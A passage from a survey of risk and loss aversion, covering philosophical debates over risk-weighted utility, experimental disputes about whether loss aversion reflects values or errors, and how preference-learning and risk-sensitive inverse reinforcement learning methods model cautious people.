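The usual objection appeals to the independence axiom, which requires people to ignore whatever two options have in common. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies to arguments of this kind that the contribution of one part of a gamble depends on the rest. In D, the $1 million on ticket 1 completes a guarantee, while in B it only improves a small chance. She says that assuming otherwise begs the question. Her reply makes the preference understandable, but it will mainly persuade readers who already think a guarantee can matter for its own sake.

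Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, treats the value someone gives a gamble as an estimate of what it will turn out to be worth. If one bet pays 100 on heads and another pays 100 on tails, each is valued at 50 under expected utility and at 25 under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p². However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for expected utility and 6,250 for Buchak's rule. Buchak answers that a decision theory should rank options, not forecast their results. She concedes that people who follow her theory are not trying to be accurate in the ordinary sense.

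Rachael Briggs raised the most serious difficulty, which comes from choices made in sequence. Rhoda, Buchak's name for the person with r(p) = p² in the Allais example, must choose between C and D. Before she does, someone offers her a small sum to hear whether the ticket is one of the first 11. If it is, C gives her ten chances in eleven of $5 million, which is worth (10/11)²×2 = 1.65 to her, against 1 for the certain $1 million from D, so she will choose C. If it is not, C and D pay the same. Accepting the offer therefore leaves her with C plus the payment, but if the payment is small enough, she prefers D without it.

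If Rhoda foresees all this, she turns down free information and free money, even though accepting both and then sticking with D would have left her better off whatever the ticket turned out to be.

Buchak's reply depends on what a person is. If each momentary self decides alone and can only predict what later selves will do, then D plus the payment was never available to the Rhoda who had to decide, and none of her selves chose badly. If Rhoda is instead one agent who lasts through time, she can resolve to keep D and collect the payment. Buchak accepts that, on her theory, the first view can't be combined with the demand that a person's decisions make sense as a whole. The second view also has a drawback, since Rhoda has to take the $1 million at a moment when she would rather gamble.

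In practice, Rhoda also cannot always split a complicated decision into parts and value each separately, because the value of one part can depend on the others. Despite these problems, *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) develops the theory further.

### Valuing chances themselves

Stefánsson and Bradley agree with Buchak that attitudes to risk are not just attitudes to money, but they think these attitudes are desires. Bob would rather have a sure sum than a bet with the same average payoff. He hedges his bets to get that certainty, just as people act to get other things they want.

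In their theory, a person assigns value to chances as well as to outcomes, so someone can value dollars linearly and still prefer $50 to a 50% chance of $100. They cite data from Kahneman and Tversky in which the median participant valued a 50% chance of $100 at $36. If the value of money is linear, that chance is worth 36% as much as a certain $100. But the data show only how people exchange money for chances, so the same answer could arise because each extra dollar matters less to people than the last.

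An earlier paper, *How Valuable are Chances?* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2015), describes a mountaineer who has no wish to die but thinks a climb is worth little without some danger. It also describes a son who doesn't want his father's spare watch but is outraged when it goes straight to his sibling. He is satisfied once his father agrees to toss a coin for it. Both care about having a chance of something they don't want.

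Expected utility theory can account for such concerns only by including them in the outcomes. Stefánsson and Bradley prove that the theory follows from two principles. The first is that people should match their confidence to the known objective chances. The second is that the chance of an event should not matter once a person knows whether the event happened. They accept the first but reject the second, because they regard it as a claim about what is worth caring about rather than a test of consistency.

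If they are right, pure risk aversion belongs in the reward function, but the function has to score chances as well as results. The function's shape may also vary from one good to another. A professional gambler can be neutral about risk in the casino and very careful with their health, so a learner shouldn't assume that caution about one good carries over to another.

### Writing risk into the outcomes

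Defenders of expected utility can accommodate many of these cases by describing the outcomes in more detail. In the Allais choices, someone who chooses C and draws ticket 1 wins nothing after passing up a certain $1 million. They may find that worse than winning nothing in gamble A, where no certain prize was on offer. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, winning nothing in C must have a utility below −9 to make D better than C. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.2, any utility below −1 is enough. The son's two results can likewise be described as "no watch after a fair toss" and "no watch and no chance of one".

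It is hard to know when to stop redescribing outcomes. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. These preferences are circular, but the inconsistency disappears if "tea when coffee was available" and "tea when juice was available" count as different outcomes. With enough freedom to redescribe, almost any choices become consistent, and expected utility no longer rules anything out. Buchak adds that an observer could then attribute to the person any of countless utility functions and any beliefs about probability.

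Pettigrew proposed a stricter method for turning the choices of someone like Rhoda into expected-utility choices. It multiplies the utility of each outcome by a factor that depends on the outcome's rank and probability. Buchak applies it to a gamble whose outcomes have utilities of 3, 5, 5 and 6. The new scores are 5.1, 5.5, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome gets the lowest score. Subtracting 3 from every original utility changes none of Rhoda's choices, but the worst outcome then gets the lowest score instead. The new scores therefore reproduce her choices but don't measure how much she wants each outcome.

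Stefánsson and Bradley allow a limited kind of redescription, in which objective chances become part of what people value. They think this is justified because people like the mountaineer really care about chances. But choices may not show whether someone cares about chances. Thoma imagines two people who make the same choices, although one cares only about money and the other also cares about the probability of avoiding any loss.

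## What choices that look loss-averse may come from

The value and bias readings predict the same answer to every bet, so observing more bets cannot show which is right. Explanations of how people reach their answers are easier to test, because they predict different responses when the default, the presentation or the person's experience changes. Someone may turn down the $150/$100 gamble because losses really weigh more with them, or because refusing means doing nothing. They may not have worked out what the gamble is worth, or may not know how much either result would matter to them. Which explanation is right also affects how much of a preference there is to respect, since a person who skips the calculation reveals less about what they want than one who does it and still refuses.

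### How large λ is, and for whom

Researchers usually measure λ by finding a bet that leaves a person indifferent. Take a chance p of winning x and a chance 1 − p of losing y. In Brown, Imai and colleagues' *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021), the condition for someone to find this bet exactly as good as no bet is

λ = [w⁺(p) / w⁻(1 − p)] × [u(x) / u(y)]

Here u is basic utility, the utility function that remains in prospect theory after removing λ and probability weighting. For simplicity, u has the same shape for gains and losses.

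For an even bet, with linear utility and equal weights, the formula reduces to x/y. The median student in the 1992 experiment needed a possible gain of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100, which gives a λ of 2.02. With the 1992 estimates of curvature and probability weighting, the same answer gives about 1.72. Some studies let the utility curve bend differently for gains and losses, which makes λ depend on the unit of money. With exponents of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, a λ of 2 in dollars becomes 1.26 in cents, although the person's choices stay the same. A learner that takes λ from a published study therefore has to use the rest of that study's formula too.

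Brown and colleagues gathered 607 estimates of loss aversion from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. In the 2024 published version, the mean is 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Few features of the studies made much difference to the estimates. The raw estimates are skewed, with a median of 1.69, and about 94% of them are above 1. One estimate often summarises a whole sample, so this figure is not the share of people who are loss averse.

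Other ways of pooling the evidence give lower figures. Brown and colleagues cite an analysis of consumer brand choice that put λ at 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between estimates. Another team fitted a single model to the raw data behind 19 estimates and got an average of 1.31. These differences are large enough to change the predicted choice in the $150/$100 gamble. With linear utility, the gamble is worth 75 − 97.75 = −22.75 at λ = 1.955, so the person refuses it, but 75 − 65.5 = +9.5 at λ = 1.31, so the person accepts.

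An average also hides large differences between people. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Jonathan Chapman, Erik Snowberg and colleagues measured attitudes to losses in representative samples of the US population. About half the participants were loss tolerant, meaning that they gave losses less weight than gains, and many accepted bets that lose money on average. Only about a quarter of people in college-aged laboratory samples were loss tolerant, so the students who supplied much of the early evidence were unusually loss averse. A learner that assumed λ = 2 for everyone would initially treat about half its users as loss averse when they are loss tolerant.

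Chapman and colleagues also found loss aversion more often among people with higher cognitive ability, which counts against the view that it comes simply from poor reasoning.

Replications of prospect theory as a whole provide limited evidence about λ. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 study in 2020 with more than 4,000 participants in 19 countries. According to IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020), people answered nearly every question as the original participants had. But most of those questions offered only gains or only losses. When every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies the value of both options and cancels out, so only bets that mix gains and losses can reveal it.

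### Inertia

In many experiments on loss aversion, the option that avoids a loss is also the one that changes nothing. People who refuse a bet or refuse to sell a mug simply keep what they have. David Gal (2006), in *A Psychological Law of Inertia and the Illusion of Loss Aversion*, argued that a tendency to stay put could alone explain such behaviour. People's preferences are often vague, and someone with no clear preference between two options has no reason to switch. In one of Gal's examples, people offered a quarter minted in Philadelphia for their own quarter minted in Denver tend to keep their own, though it is hard to believe that parting with it would hurt.

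Gal and Derek Rucker (2018) went further in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*. They reviewed the evidence and concluded that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains do. In their view, which matters more depends on the context.

Reversing the default would help separate the accounts. An experimenter could give people the $150/$100 gamble and let it run unless they cancel it. People driven by inertia would let it run, while someone with λ = 2 who still compares the results with the money they had before would cancel. Letting it run would not be conclusive evidence of inertia, though, because a person might come to regard the gamble as theirs and adopt a new reference point.

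The students of 1992 wanted premiums of $36, $102 and $130 over possible losses of $25, $100 and $150. If they had disliked acting by a fixed amount, the premium would have been the same each time. The gains they wanted were 2.4, 2.0 and 1.9 times the loss, which is much closer to constant, as loss aversion predicts. Someone who favours the inertia explanation can answer that people feel less sure about larger bets and so need more to move them. With that amendment, the two accounts predict roughly the same numbers.

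Kellen Mrkva, Eric Johnson and colleagues (2020) defended loss aversion in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, using five samples totalling 17,720 people. Loss aversion was weaker among people who knew more about what they were choosing or had more experience with it, and stronger among older people, but it did not vanish. The study is good evidence that the behaviour is widespread and varies predictably, but weaker evidence about its cause. Knowledge and experience should also make vague preferences clearer, which would reduce inertia on Gal's account.

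Gal's criticism implies that a system that has only seen its user accept or decline offers cannot tell whether the user dislikes losses or dislikes change. If it then helps the user divide new savings between two funds they don't already hold, it has no good reason to assume they will give losses extra weight.

### Lotteries and their riskless mirrors

The pattern may have little to do with losses or the status quo. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether it appears without risk. He showed participants sets of 100 boxes, each with a dollar amount inside. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the other version, which he calls a deterministic mirror, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes. If 90 boxes contain $25 and ten are empty, the lottery offers a 90% chance of $25, while the mirror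 offers $22.50 for certain. Participants see the same boxes and have to combine the same numbers in both versions, but the mirror involves no risk.

Participants valued a set of boxes by working down a list of choices between the set and a sure amount that rose by $1 per row. The row where they switched to the sure amount gave the value. In the list used to measure loss aversion, half of the boxes contained a loss of $10 or $15, the other half contained a gain that rose by $2 per row, and the alternative was $0. The larger the gain a participant needed before choosing the boxes, the larger their apparent λ.

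The mirror of the $150/$100 gamble has 50 boxes containing $150 and 50 containing −$100, and it always pays $25. Nobody can lose money by taking it, so no attitude to loss, however strong, is a reason to choose $0 instead.

In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued both lotteries and mirrors, in random order. Their choices between lotteries and $0 implied a λ between 1.5 and nearly 2, and their choices between mirrors and $0 were similar. Oprea estimates that loss aversion was about 80% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and that the pattern usually attributed to probability weighting was about 97% as strong. People whose valuations of lotteries deviated more from the average payoff also tended to deviate more when valuing mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors, whereas everyone would have if the patterns came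 purely from attitudes to risk.

Oprea attributes the patterns to complexity, meaning the effort or difficulty of working out what an option is worth. He thinks people are more likely to be choosing to make a rough guess than struggling with the arithmetic, because the results barely changed when he used rounder amounts and four boxes instead of 100. The patterns were stronger among people who chose quickly, gave different answers when a question came up twice or did badly on puzzles that reward reflection. Participants also seemed to know that they were guessing, since those who thought their own choices were imprecise showed the patterns more strongly.

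Inertia, or a reluctance to act, cannot explain why participants wanted such large gains, because they had to click whether they chose $0 or the boxes. They may still have seen $0 as the status quo.

Oprea concludes that these patterns reveal little about people's tastes for risk or loss and that policy should not accommodate them, but he does not conclude that genuine loss aversion is absent. Genuine loss aversion could explain the difference between lotteries and mirrors, although risk may also make a problem harder to think about and so cause extra mistakes. The difference was larger among university students playing for five times the money, whose loss aversion in mirrors was 54% as strong as in lotteries.

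These percentages could serve as a rough guide to π, the share of the extra weight on losses that counts for a person's welfare. If the extra weight that appears in mirrors is all error and the rest is all value, the online sample implies π = 0.2 and the student sample implies π = 0.46. For a person with λ = 2, the $150/$100 gamble is worth 25 − 50π, which is +15 using the online figure and +2 using the student figure. An assistant should accept it in both cases, though only narrowly in the second. The calculation depends on the assumption that mirrors isolate the mistakes people make in lotteries, which critics soon challenged.

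### Confusion or complexity

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (2025). They found that 75% of participants had answered at least one comprehension question wrongly. Mirrors confused participants more than lotteries did, and some probably mistook them for lotteries. Among the 25% who made no errors, the median participant valued mirrors at their average payoff and lotteries much as prospect theory predicts.

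Simonsohn gives further evidence on his blog, Data Colada, that Oprea's participants were confused. About 21% of them valued a 90% chance of $25 less than a 10% chance, or made a similarly plain error, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even participants with perfect comprehension scores made such errors 12.4% of the time.

Confusion can produce the patterns that prospect theory describes. People who pick a row at random from a list of values between $0 and $25 will give an average of about $12.50. A 10% chance of $25 is worth only $2.50 on average and a 90% chance is worth $22.50, so random answers are too high on average for the small chance and too low for the large one. Random answers can also look loss averse if most of the gains on the list are larger than the loss. People who answer carelessly tend to do so for both lotteries and mirrors, which creates a correlation between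 the two sets of answers without any shared attitude or rule of thumb.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) objects that the result depends on using medians. Among participants with no comprehension errors, the average valuation of mirrors still differed from the correct one in the direction of prospect theory in every task behind the original claim. About three-quarters of these participants' valuation errors were in that direction, and their errors on lotteries and mirrors were still strongly correlated. He adds that he included the comprehension questions to teach people the rules, not to measure confusion, and that error rates fell sharply from one question to the next.

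Both sets of figures can be correct. The typical participant who understood the instructions valued mirrors correctly, while a sizeable minority did not and mostly erred in the same direction. The disagreement is about why that minority erred, and the direction of the errors can't settle it because random answers on such a scale lean the same way.

Choices that look loss-averse may come from the valuation method itself. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* (Sohn, 2025) reports that 55% of participants, when valuing mirrors, put a lower value on 90 boxes of $25 than on 10 such boxes. Random choices by these participants produced most of the anomalies, and those who didn't make this error gave values much closer to the correct ones. In Oprea's own paper, replacing the lists with another standard procedure changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

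Simple choices between two options avoid the problem of random answers drifting towards the middle of a scale, but the results so far conflict. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices over lotteries and mirrors. Simonsohn describes on Data Colada an experiment by George Wu that found large differences. Wu's participants were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones, but showed no such difference with mirrors.

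### What happens when people recognise a riskless task

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, with several experiments and more than 4,000 participants. People chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30. The gamble's average payoff was $1 above the sure amount in half of the tasks and $1 below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about the average would choose the sure amount 50% of the time. In the riskless version, a fixed payment that participants had to calculate replaced the chance of $30.

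In their main experiment, some participants described each option's possible payments just before choosing. They treated a riskless option as risky in 12% of the riskless tasks. When they made this mistake, they chose the simpler, "safe" option 71% of the time, compared with 53% when they did not. A later experiment with 1,200 participants copied Oprea's presentation more closely, and half of the participants also saw a prominent reminder that the riskless tasks involved no risk.

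| Participants | Chose the safe option, risky tasks | Chose the "safe" option, riskless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, payments described after all choices | 76% | 64% |
| Main experiment, payments described before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| Oprea's presentation, no reminder | 78% | 60% |
| Oprea's presentation, with reminder | 76% | 53% |
| Oprea's presentation, some comprehension errors | 75% | 58% |
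| Oprea's presentation, no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |

The apparent risk aversion in the riskless tasks largely disappeared as people understood those tasks better. It stayed in the risky tasks, where it was slightly stronger among people who made no comprehension errors. If caution about risk were mostly a product of inattention, those people should have shown less of it.

These experiments are a serious problem for Oprea's account of risk aversion, but they do not test loss aversion. No option could cost participants money, so λ had no role. Bernheim and colleagues also do not claim that the risky choices were sound. Checking whether people understood the task missed many objectively bad choices in the riskless version, and it may miss bad choices under risk too. They also asked participants how confident they were, but this worked poorly because participants often reported low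 confidence when they had chosen the gamble and did not know how it would turn out. Such low confidence does not show whether they regretted the choice.

Bernheim and colleagues doubt that researchers can prove someone has the wrong objective if that person understands every option and its consequences. That leaves researchers to look for misunderstandings and failed calculations.

### Would mirrors prove loss aversion irrational?

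Even if a cleaner experiment found loss aversion in mirrors, which involve no risk, researchers would disagree about what it meant. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, expects such an experiment is possible and thinks it would support prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general features of perception. People judge temperature or brightness by comparing it with what they are used to, and the theory extends this to money. Kahneman and Tversky would therefore have expected the same pattern without risk. In Wakker's view, complexity helps explain loss aversion and does not replace it.

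Wakker also notes that the 1979 paper described departures from expected utility as leading to "normatively unacceptable consequences". He therefore credits Oprea with showing more convincingly that loss aversion is irrational.

Much of this disagreement is about what "preference" means. Oprea uses the word only for what bears on a person's welfare, while Wakker, like most economists, uses it for whatever choices reveal. Their advice for a preference learner is almost the same, which is to use λ to predict choices and leave it out of the reward function.

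The case for leaving it out is weaker than either of them suggests. Refusing the mirror of the $150/$100 gamble is a mistake because the person forgoes a certain $25, whereas refusing the gamble itself avoids a real chance of losing $100. A habit of looking at losses first could cause both refusals but be useful only in the gamble. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that people who don't want to do the sum in a riskless task may fall back on their ordinary attitude to risk. The error in the mirror would then come from applying a genuine preference where it doesn't belong. They found limited support for this in their data.

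### Reference points as information

People may also be uncertain how much they would value an option, even when they know exactly what it pays. *Reference Points as Information* (Dean, Enke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they use reference points to help them judge its value. For example, someone may be unable to say how satisfying it would be to earn $90 today, but they know it would be less satisfying than the $100 they usually earn.

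The simplest version of the model concerns one option with an unknown utility u. The person starts with a rough expectation, a normal distribution with mean ū. They then think about the option and form an impression s, which is correct on average but noisy. Bayes' rule combines the two into an estimate

m = k·s + (1 − k)·ū

where k is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the impression is noisier. If the person expected a utility of 10, gets an impression of 20 and has k = 0.5, the estimate is 15. Uncertainty makes them respond too little to how good the option really is.

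Next they compare the option with a reference point whose utility, r, they know. In the simplest case they can tell without error whether the option is better or worse. If it is better, they can rule out every utility below r, and the estimate rises to

m + σ·φ(t) / (1 − Φ(t)), where t = (r − m)/σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of their belief before the comparison, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. If the option is worse, they rule out values above r, and the estimate falls to m − σ·φ(t)/Φ(t).

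A person might estimate an option's value at 10, with σ = 4, when the reference point is also worth 10. Learning that the option is better than the reference point raises the estimate to 13.2, and learning that it is worse lowers it to 6.8. The estimates for two options that seemed equally good can therefore end up more than six units apart because one option is better than the reference point and the other is worse. With σ = 1, the estimates would be only 10.8 and 9.2. With σ = 4 and a reference point worth 2, learning that the option is better would add just 0.2, because the person was already almost sure of that.

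Estimated value therefore changes steeply near the reference point and slowly elsewhere. Dean and colleagues show that this can produce behaviour that economists usually attribute to loss aversion. People treat the difference between losing $5 and winning $5 as larger than the difference between winning $1 and winning $11, although both are $10, because only the first crosses zero. Workers may put in just enough effort to reach their usual income, and people may bunch at other salient targets. The same reasoning could apply to the German workers who retired at 65. They may have used the official age as a guide to when stopping would be right for them, rather than feeling a loss from working longer.

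The model explains less about the refused gamble, because its simple version treats gains and losses symmetrically. If a person's beliefs are centred on the reference point and they average their estimates of the two results, the $150 win still looks bigger than the $100 loss, so they should accept. Dean and colleagues need a further assumption, which they call caution, to explain why people demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. A cautious person judges an option pessimistically when they are unsure how much they value it. Caution could also make them refuse a bet, but then it, rather than the comparison, would explain much of the refusal.

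The account makes several predictions that prospect theory does not. People who know exactly how much they value an option should show no reference effects, and the effects should be strongest for difficult or unfamiliar choices. They should usually be weaker when people know little about the value of the reference point. A better reference point should also have two opposing effects. It makes an option more likely to fall short, which lowers the option's estimated value, but an option that still beats it gains more from the comparison, because a wine that beats an excellent one, for example, is probably excellent too. In prospect theory, raising the reference point only makes outcomes look worse.

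The account also predicts that people will use the reference point that helps them most in judging the options at hand. If they know all the candidates equally well, the most useful one is the outcome they expect on average. But the status quo can be more useful if they know it much better and it isn't too different from what usually happens.

Early evidence fits the prediction about uncertainty. Dean and colleagues cite an experiment in which making decisions less uncertain weakened reference effects, and a study in which investors reacted more strongly to whether earnings beat expectations when the company was harder to value. Neither finding rules out genuine loss aversion, which Dean and colleagues deliberately left out of their model to see how much information alone could explain. They expect that both information and loss aversion may play a role, and they leave their relative importance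 to future research.

### What each account asks of a preference learner

If losses really weigh more with a person, a learner should include λ in the reward function and estimate it for that person, starting from a wide range that includes values below 1. The extra weight should persist after a clear explanation, a change of default and plenty of experience with similar stakes. An assistant should refuse the $150/$100 gamble for someone with λ = 2. Refusing still requires the normative judgment that a stable weight on losses is worth respecting, but in this case the weight doesn't come from a misunderstanding.

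If inertia is the cause, the learner should replace λ with a bonus for whichever option is already in place. It should test this by varying the default and by checking that the user shows no special caution about losses when they have no current option. In deciding whether to help the user switch, the learner should count real effort or disruption against the change, as when employees switch out of a default pension plan, but not the user's failure to consider the alternative.

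On Oprea's account, the assistant should work out the consequences of each option, present them simply and ask again. It should also give less weight to choices that people made quickly between complicated options. Bernheim and colleagues point out that a shortcut may be sensible for a person who wants to save effort, yet someone who can do the calculation more easily could still improve on the choice. An AI assistant is often in that position. But showing the average payoff may not be enough. The average is all a person needs to value a mirror, while a person facing a gamble must still decide how they feel about the risk. Oprea cites studies in which displaying the average barely changed people's choices. A user who still refuses after seeing "+$25 on average" may have a real preference or may still find the decision hard.

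On the information account, the user may have a settled reward function but not fully know it. The learner should then treat choices about unfamiliar things as weak evidence and rely more on what the user chooses after experiencing the outcomes. An assistant can also help by describing what each outcome would be like, but it has to choose its comparisons carefully, because each one can change what the user believes an option is worth. If it shows a $4,800 offer for a car next to a $5,000 estimate, the user may conclude that the offer is poor. If the estimate was wrong, the assistant has misled the user about the offer's value and will then learn from a choice that its own mistake produced.

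The accounts can all be true of one person, and a learner can assign a probability to each. It should then ask questions to which the accounts predict different answers. If a user refuses the $150/$100 gamble, the learner would find out little by offering a second bet with slightly different amounts, so it would do better to offer the same gamble with the default reversed, or after the user has worked through its possible results.

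## How learning systems model risk-sensitive and loss-averse people

A system that has estimated how cautious someone is can use the estimate to predict what they will do, or it can be equally cautious when it acts for them. Suppose a model with λ = 2 correctly predicts that a person will refuse the $150/$100 gamble. A casino with this model could raise the prize to $210 to get them to accept. An assistant with the same model could decline the gamble for them, or accept it, treating refusal as a mistake. Because we can't tell from choices alone whether the extra weight on losses is a bias or a value, the designers have to decide what the system does with λ.

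### Predicting caution and adopting it

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, used prospect theory only for prediction. In one example, a self-driving car is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver, whose traffic light has just turned yellow. If the car predicts that the driver will stop and the driver speeds up, they may collide. The car therefore calculates the prospect-theory value of each action for the driver and puts those values into the Boltzmann rule to get a probability for each. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward for itself, given those probabilities, so loss aversion affects its forecast but not its own goals.

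The ordinary Boltzmann rule can't make some of these forecasts. Kwon and colleagues give the example of a choice between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130. People tend to take the $100, even though the gamble pays $104 on average. Under prospect theory with its 1992 parameter estimates, the gamble is worth only as much as a certain $74. A Boltzmann model based on average payoffs can't predict that most people choose the $100, whatever the value of β.

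To test a prospect-theory model, researchers asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light on the way to return a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would make them late and bring a different fine. The chance of the light turning red was 5% or 95%. Some questions stated the odds, others described what had happened to earlier drivers or gave no odds, and some had an eight-second limit. More participants stopped than accelerated whichever of these factors varied, even though stopping was the worse choice on average when the chance of a red light was 5%. The model, fitted to the answers, predicted them better than the ordinary Boltzmann rule did.

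In a second study, people stacked cups alongside a robot arm. The arm predicted that they would choose the cautious option and planned its movements to stay out of their way. People finished the task more efficiently with this arm than with one that used the ordinary rule, and they preferred working with it.

Kwon and colleagues call the cautious choices suboptimal, but that judgment depends on counting only the fines. A driver may also dislike running red lights, and a model that omits this could attribute the resulting caution to loss aversion. An accurate forecast is enough for a car that only has to avoid a collision, but an assistant designed to correct the driver's choices, or to drive the way the driver would, needs to know the real reason for those choices.

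Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, adopted the pattern as a goal. They simulated simple two-player games with three kinds of player: an AI that maximised its expected payoff, a model of a human who knew the payoffs and maximised prospect-theory value, and a learning agent that represented a human and also maximised prospect-theory value. The learning agent learned the ordinary payoffs and applied prospect theory only when choosing actions, so its designers could have switched off the loss aversion without retraining it.

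Waldner and colleagues wanted to study how such players interact, not to show that a real delegate should be loss averse. But someone who builds a delegate has to decide whether it should be. A delegate with λ = 2.25 would turn down a 50/50 bet to win $200 or lose $100, whether or not its owner would approve of that on reflection. Rivals who knew its λ could also predict what it would refuse.

### Risk-sensitive Q-learning and coherent risk measures

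Earlier researchers built caution into the learning process. In Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, an agent estimates the total reward, Q, that each action will eventually bring. After each step, it subtracts this estimate from the reward it received plus the reward it now expects. The result is the prediction error, and the agent adjusts Q by a fraction of it. In *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014) applied a utility function to the error before updating Q, so that disappointments could change the estimate more than pleasant surprises did.

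Suppose an agent counts negative errors double and plays the $150/$100 gamble many times. Its estimate settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

0.5×(150 − Q) = 0.5×2×(Q + 100)

The solution is about −16.7, so the agent prefers to refuse, as a person with λ = 2 does. But its reference point is its own current estimate, not the money it had before. If every amount falls by $100, the estimate also falls by $100, to −116.7, and the agent prefers to lose $100 for certain. In Kahneman's version of this problem, most people prefer the gamble. Shen and colleagues' model cannot reproduce that switch with any utility function, because one of its axioms requires that adding a fixed sum to every outcome add the same sum to the option's value.

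Their method also uses one utility function to weight both rewards and probabilities. One of their curves flattens out for large gains and losses, as prospect theory's value curve does. In an example where the outcomes are +1 and −1, that curve weights a 5% chance of the better outcome as about 0.1%. A curve that bends the other way weights it as 14%, close to the weight in the 1992 study. A learner therefore can't plug parameters fitted with this method into prospect theory's formulas.

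Shen and colleagues fitted the model to people's choices in a sequential investment task. The model explained the choices significantly better than ordinary Q-learning, and its prediction errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward. They were describing behaviour, so they did not need to consider how to act on the participants' behalf.

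Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, inferred the parameters of such an agent, including its loss aversion, from its behaviour. They slightly adjusted prospect theory's value curve near the reference point, where it is too steep for stable learning. They demonstrated the method on a small grid world and on a model of ride-sharing passengers responding to price changes, which used a company's real prices and travel times. They aimed to predict behaviour well enough to design incentives and control policies. A company that knew how strongly its passengers reacted to unexpected price rises could use this to avoid upsetting them or to charge them more.

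Another line of work replaced the utility curve with a coherent risk measure, an idea from mathematical finance. One way to understand such a measure is as the lowest average payoff over a range of probabilities. Someone who treats an even chance as anything from 35% to 65% would value the $150/$100 gamble at

0.35×150 − 0.65×100 = −12.5

and refuse it. At ten times the stakes the value is −125, so the person is equally cautious about large and small bets. The measure has no reference point and, like Shen and colleagues' model, cannot reproduce the switch in Kahneman's second problem.

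Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, credit Majumdar, Singh and colleagues with introducing risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning in 2017. Their method inferred a coherent risk measure from an expert's decisions, and either took the reward as known or inferred it too. In 2018 Singh and colleagues extended the method to more complex planning. Both versions assumed that all actions at a given step face the same source of chance, which rules out many ordinary problems. A system that imitated the expert by optimising the fitted measure would also copy the expert's caution.

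### A separate curve for risk

Lazzati and Metelli themselves keep the task and the attitude to risk apart. In their model, a person collects rewards r₁, r₂ and so on over H steps and acts so as to maximise

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

where E means the average over everything chance might bring. The reward function r describes the task, and the utility function U describes the person's attitude to uncertainty in the total. A straight line means risk neutrality, while a curve that flattens out means caution. When nothing depends on chance, U makes no difference, because the largest total also has the largest utility.

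Because U applies to the total, the best action can depend on what the person has already earned. Lazzati and Metelli imagine someone choosing between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Suppose the odds are even and U is the square root. A person who has earned nothing takes the €50, because √50 ≈ 7.1 is more than ½√150 ≈ 6.1. A person who has already earned €1,000 gambles, because ½√1150 + ½√1000 ≈ 32.77 is more than √1050 ≈ 32.40.

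Most IRL methods assume that choices depend only on the current situation, so they would treat different choices by the same person in the same situation as noise. Adding the running total of rewards to the description of the situation solves this, but the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Lazzati and Metelli keep that number manageable by rounding rewards to a grid.

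They provide algorithms that learn U when r is given, but leave learning both together to future work, so the method cannot yet be used to infer what someone wants. The separation is also incomplete if r is an amount of money, because U then reflects both wariness of risk and the declining value of each extra euro.

Even with r known, behaviour in one environment leaves U uncertain. If U(0) = 0 and U(150) = 1, someone who prefers a certain €50 to an even chance of €150 reveals only that U(50) is at least 0.5. They would take the gamble at a 70% chance of winning if U(50) is 0.51, but not if it is 0.95. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can fit the same behaviour perfectly but have no optimal policy in common once the odds or the rewards change. A policy that is almost optimal under one utility function can also be much worse under the other, so a system that picks the wrong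 function may imitate the person badly.

Observing the same person's choices in several environments, such as gambles with winning chances of 60%, 70% and 80%, would place U(50) within a narrow range. Lazzati and Metelli prove that U has only one possible shape if the learner knows the optimal policies for every possible environment and reward function. No real learner will know that much, but the result shows that more varied evidence can reduce this kind of uncertainty. Such evidence can't show whether the resulting curve reflects a bias or a value.

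They propose two algorithms. CATY-UL checks a candidate curve by measuring how much utility the person's behaviour loses compared with the best possible behaviour under that curve. If the loss is small, the curve plausibly explains the behaviour. TRACTOR-UL searches for a good curve. It starts with a guessed curve, finds the best behaviour under it and compares the resulting totals with the person's. It then lowers the utility of totals that the calculated behaviour reaches more often than the person does, raises the utility of totals that the person reaches more often, and repeats.

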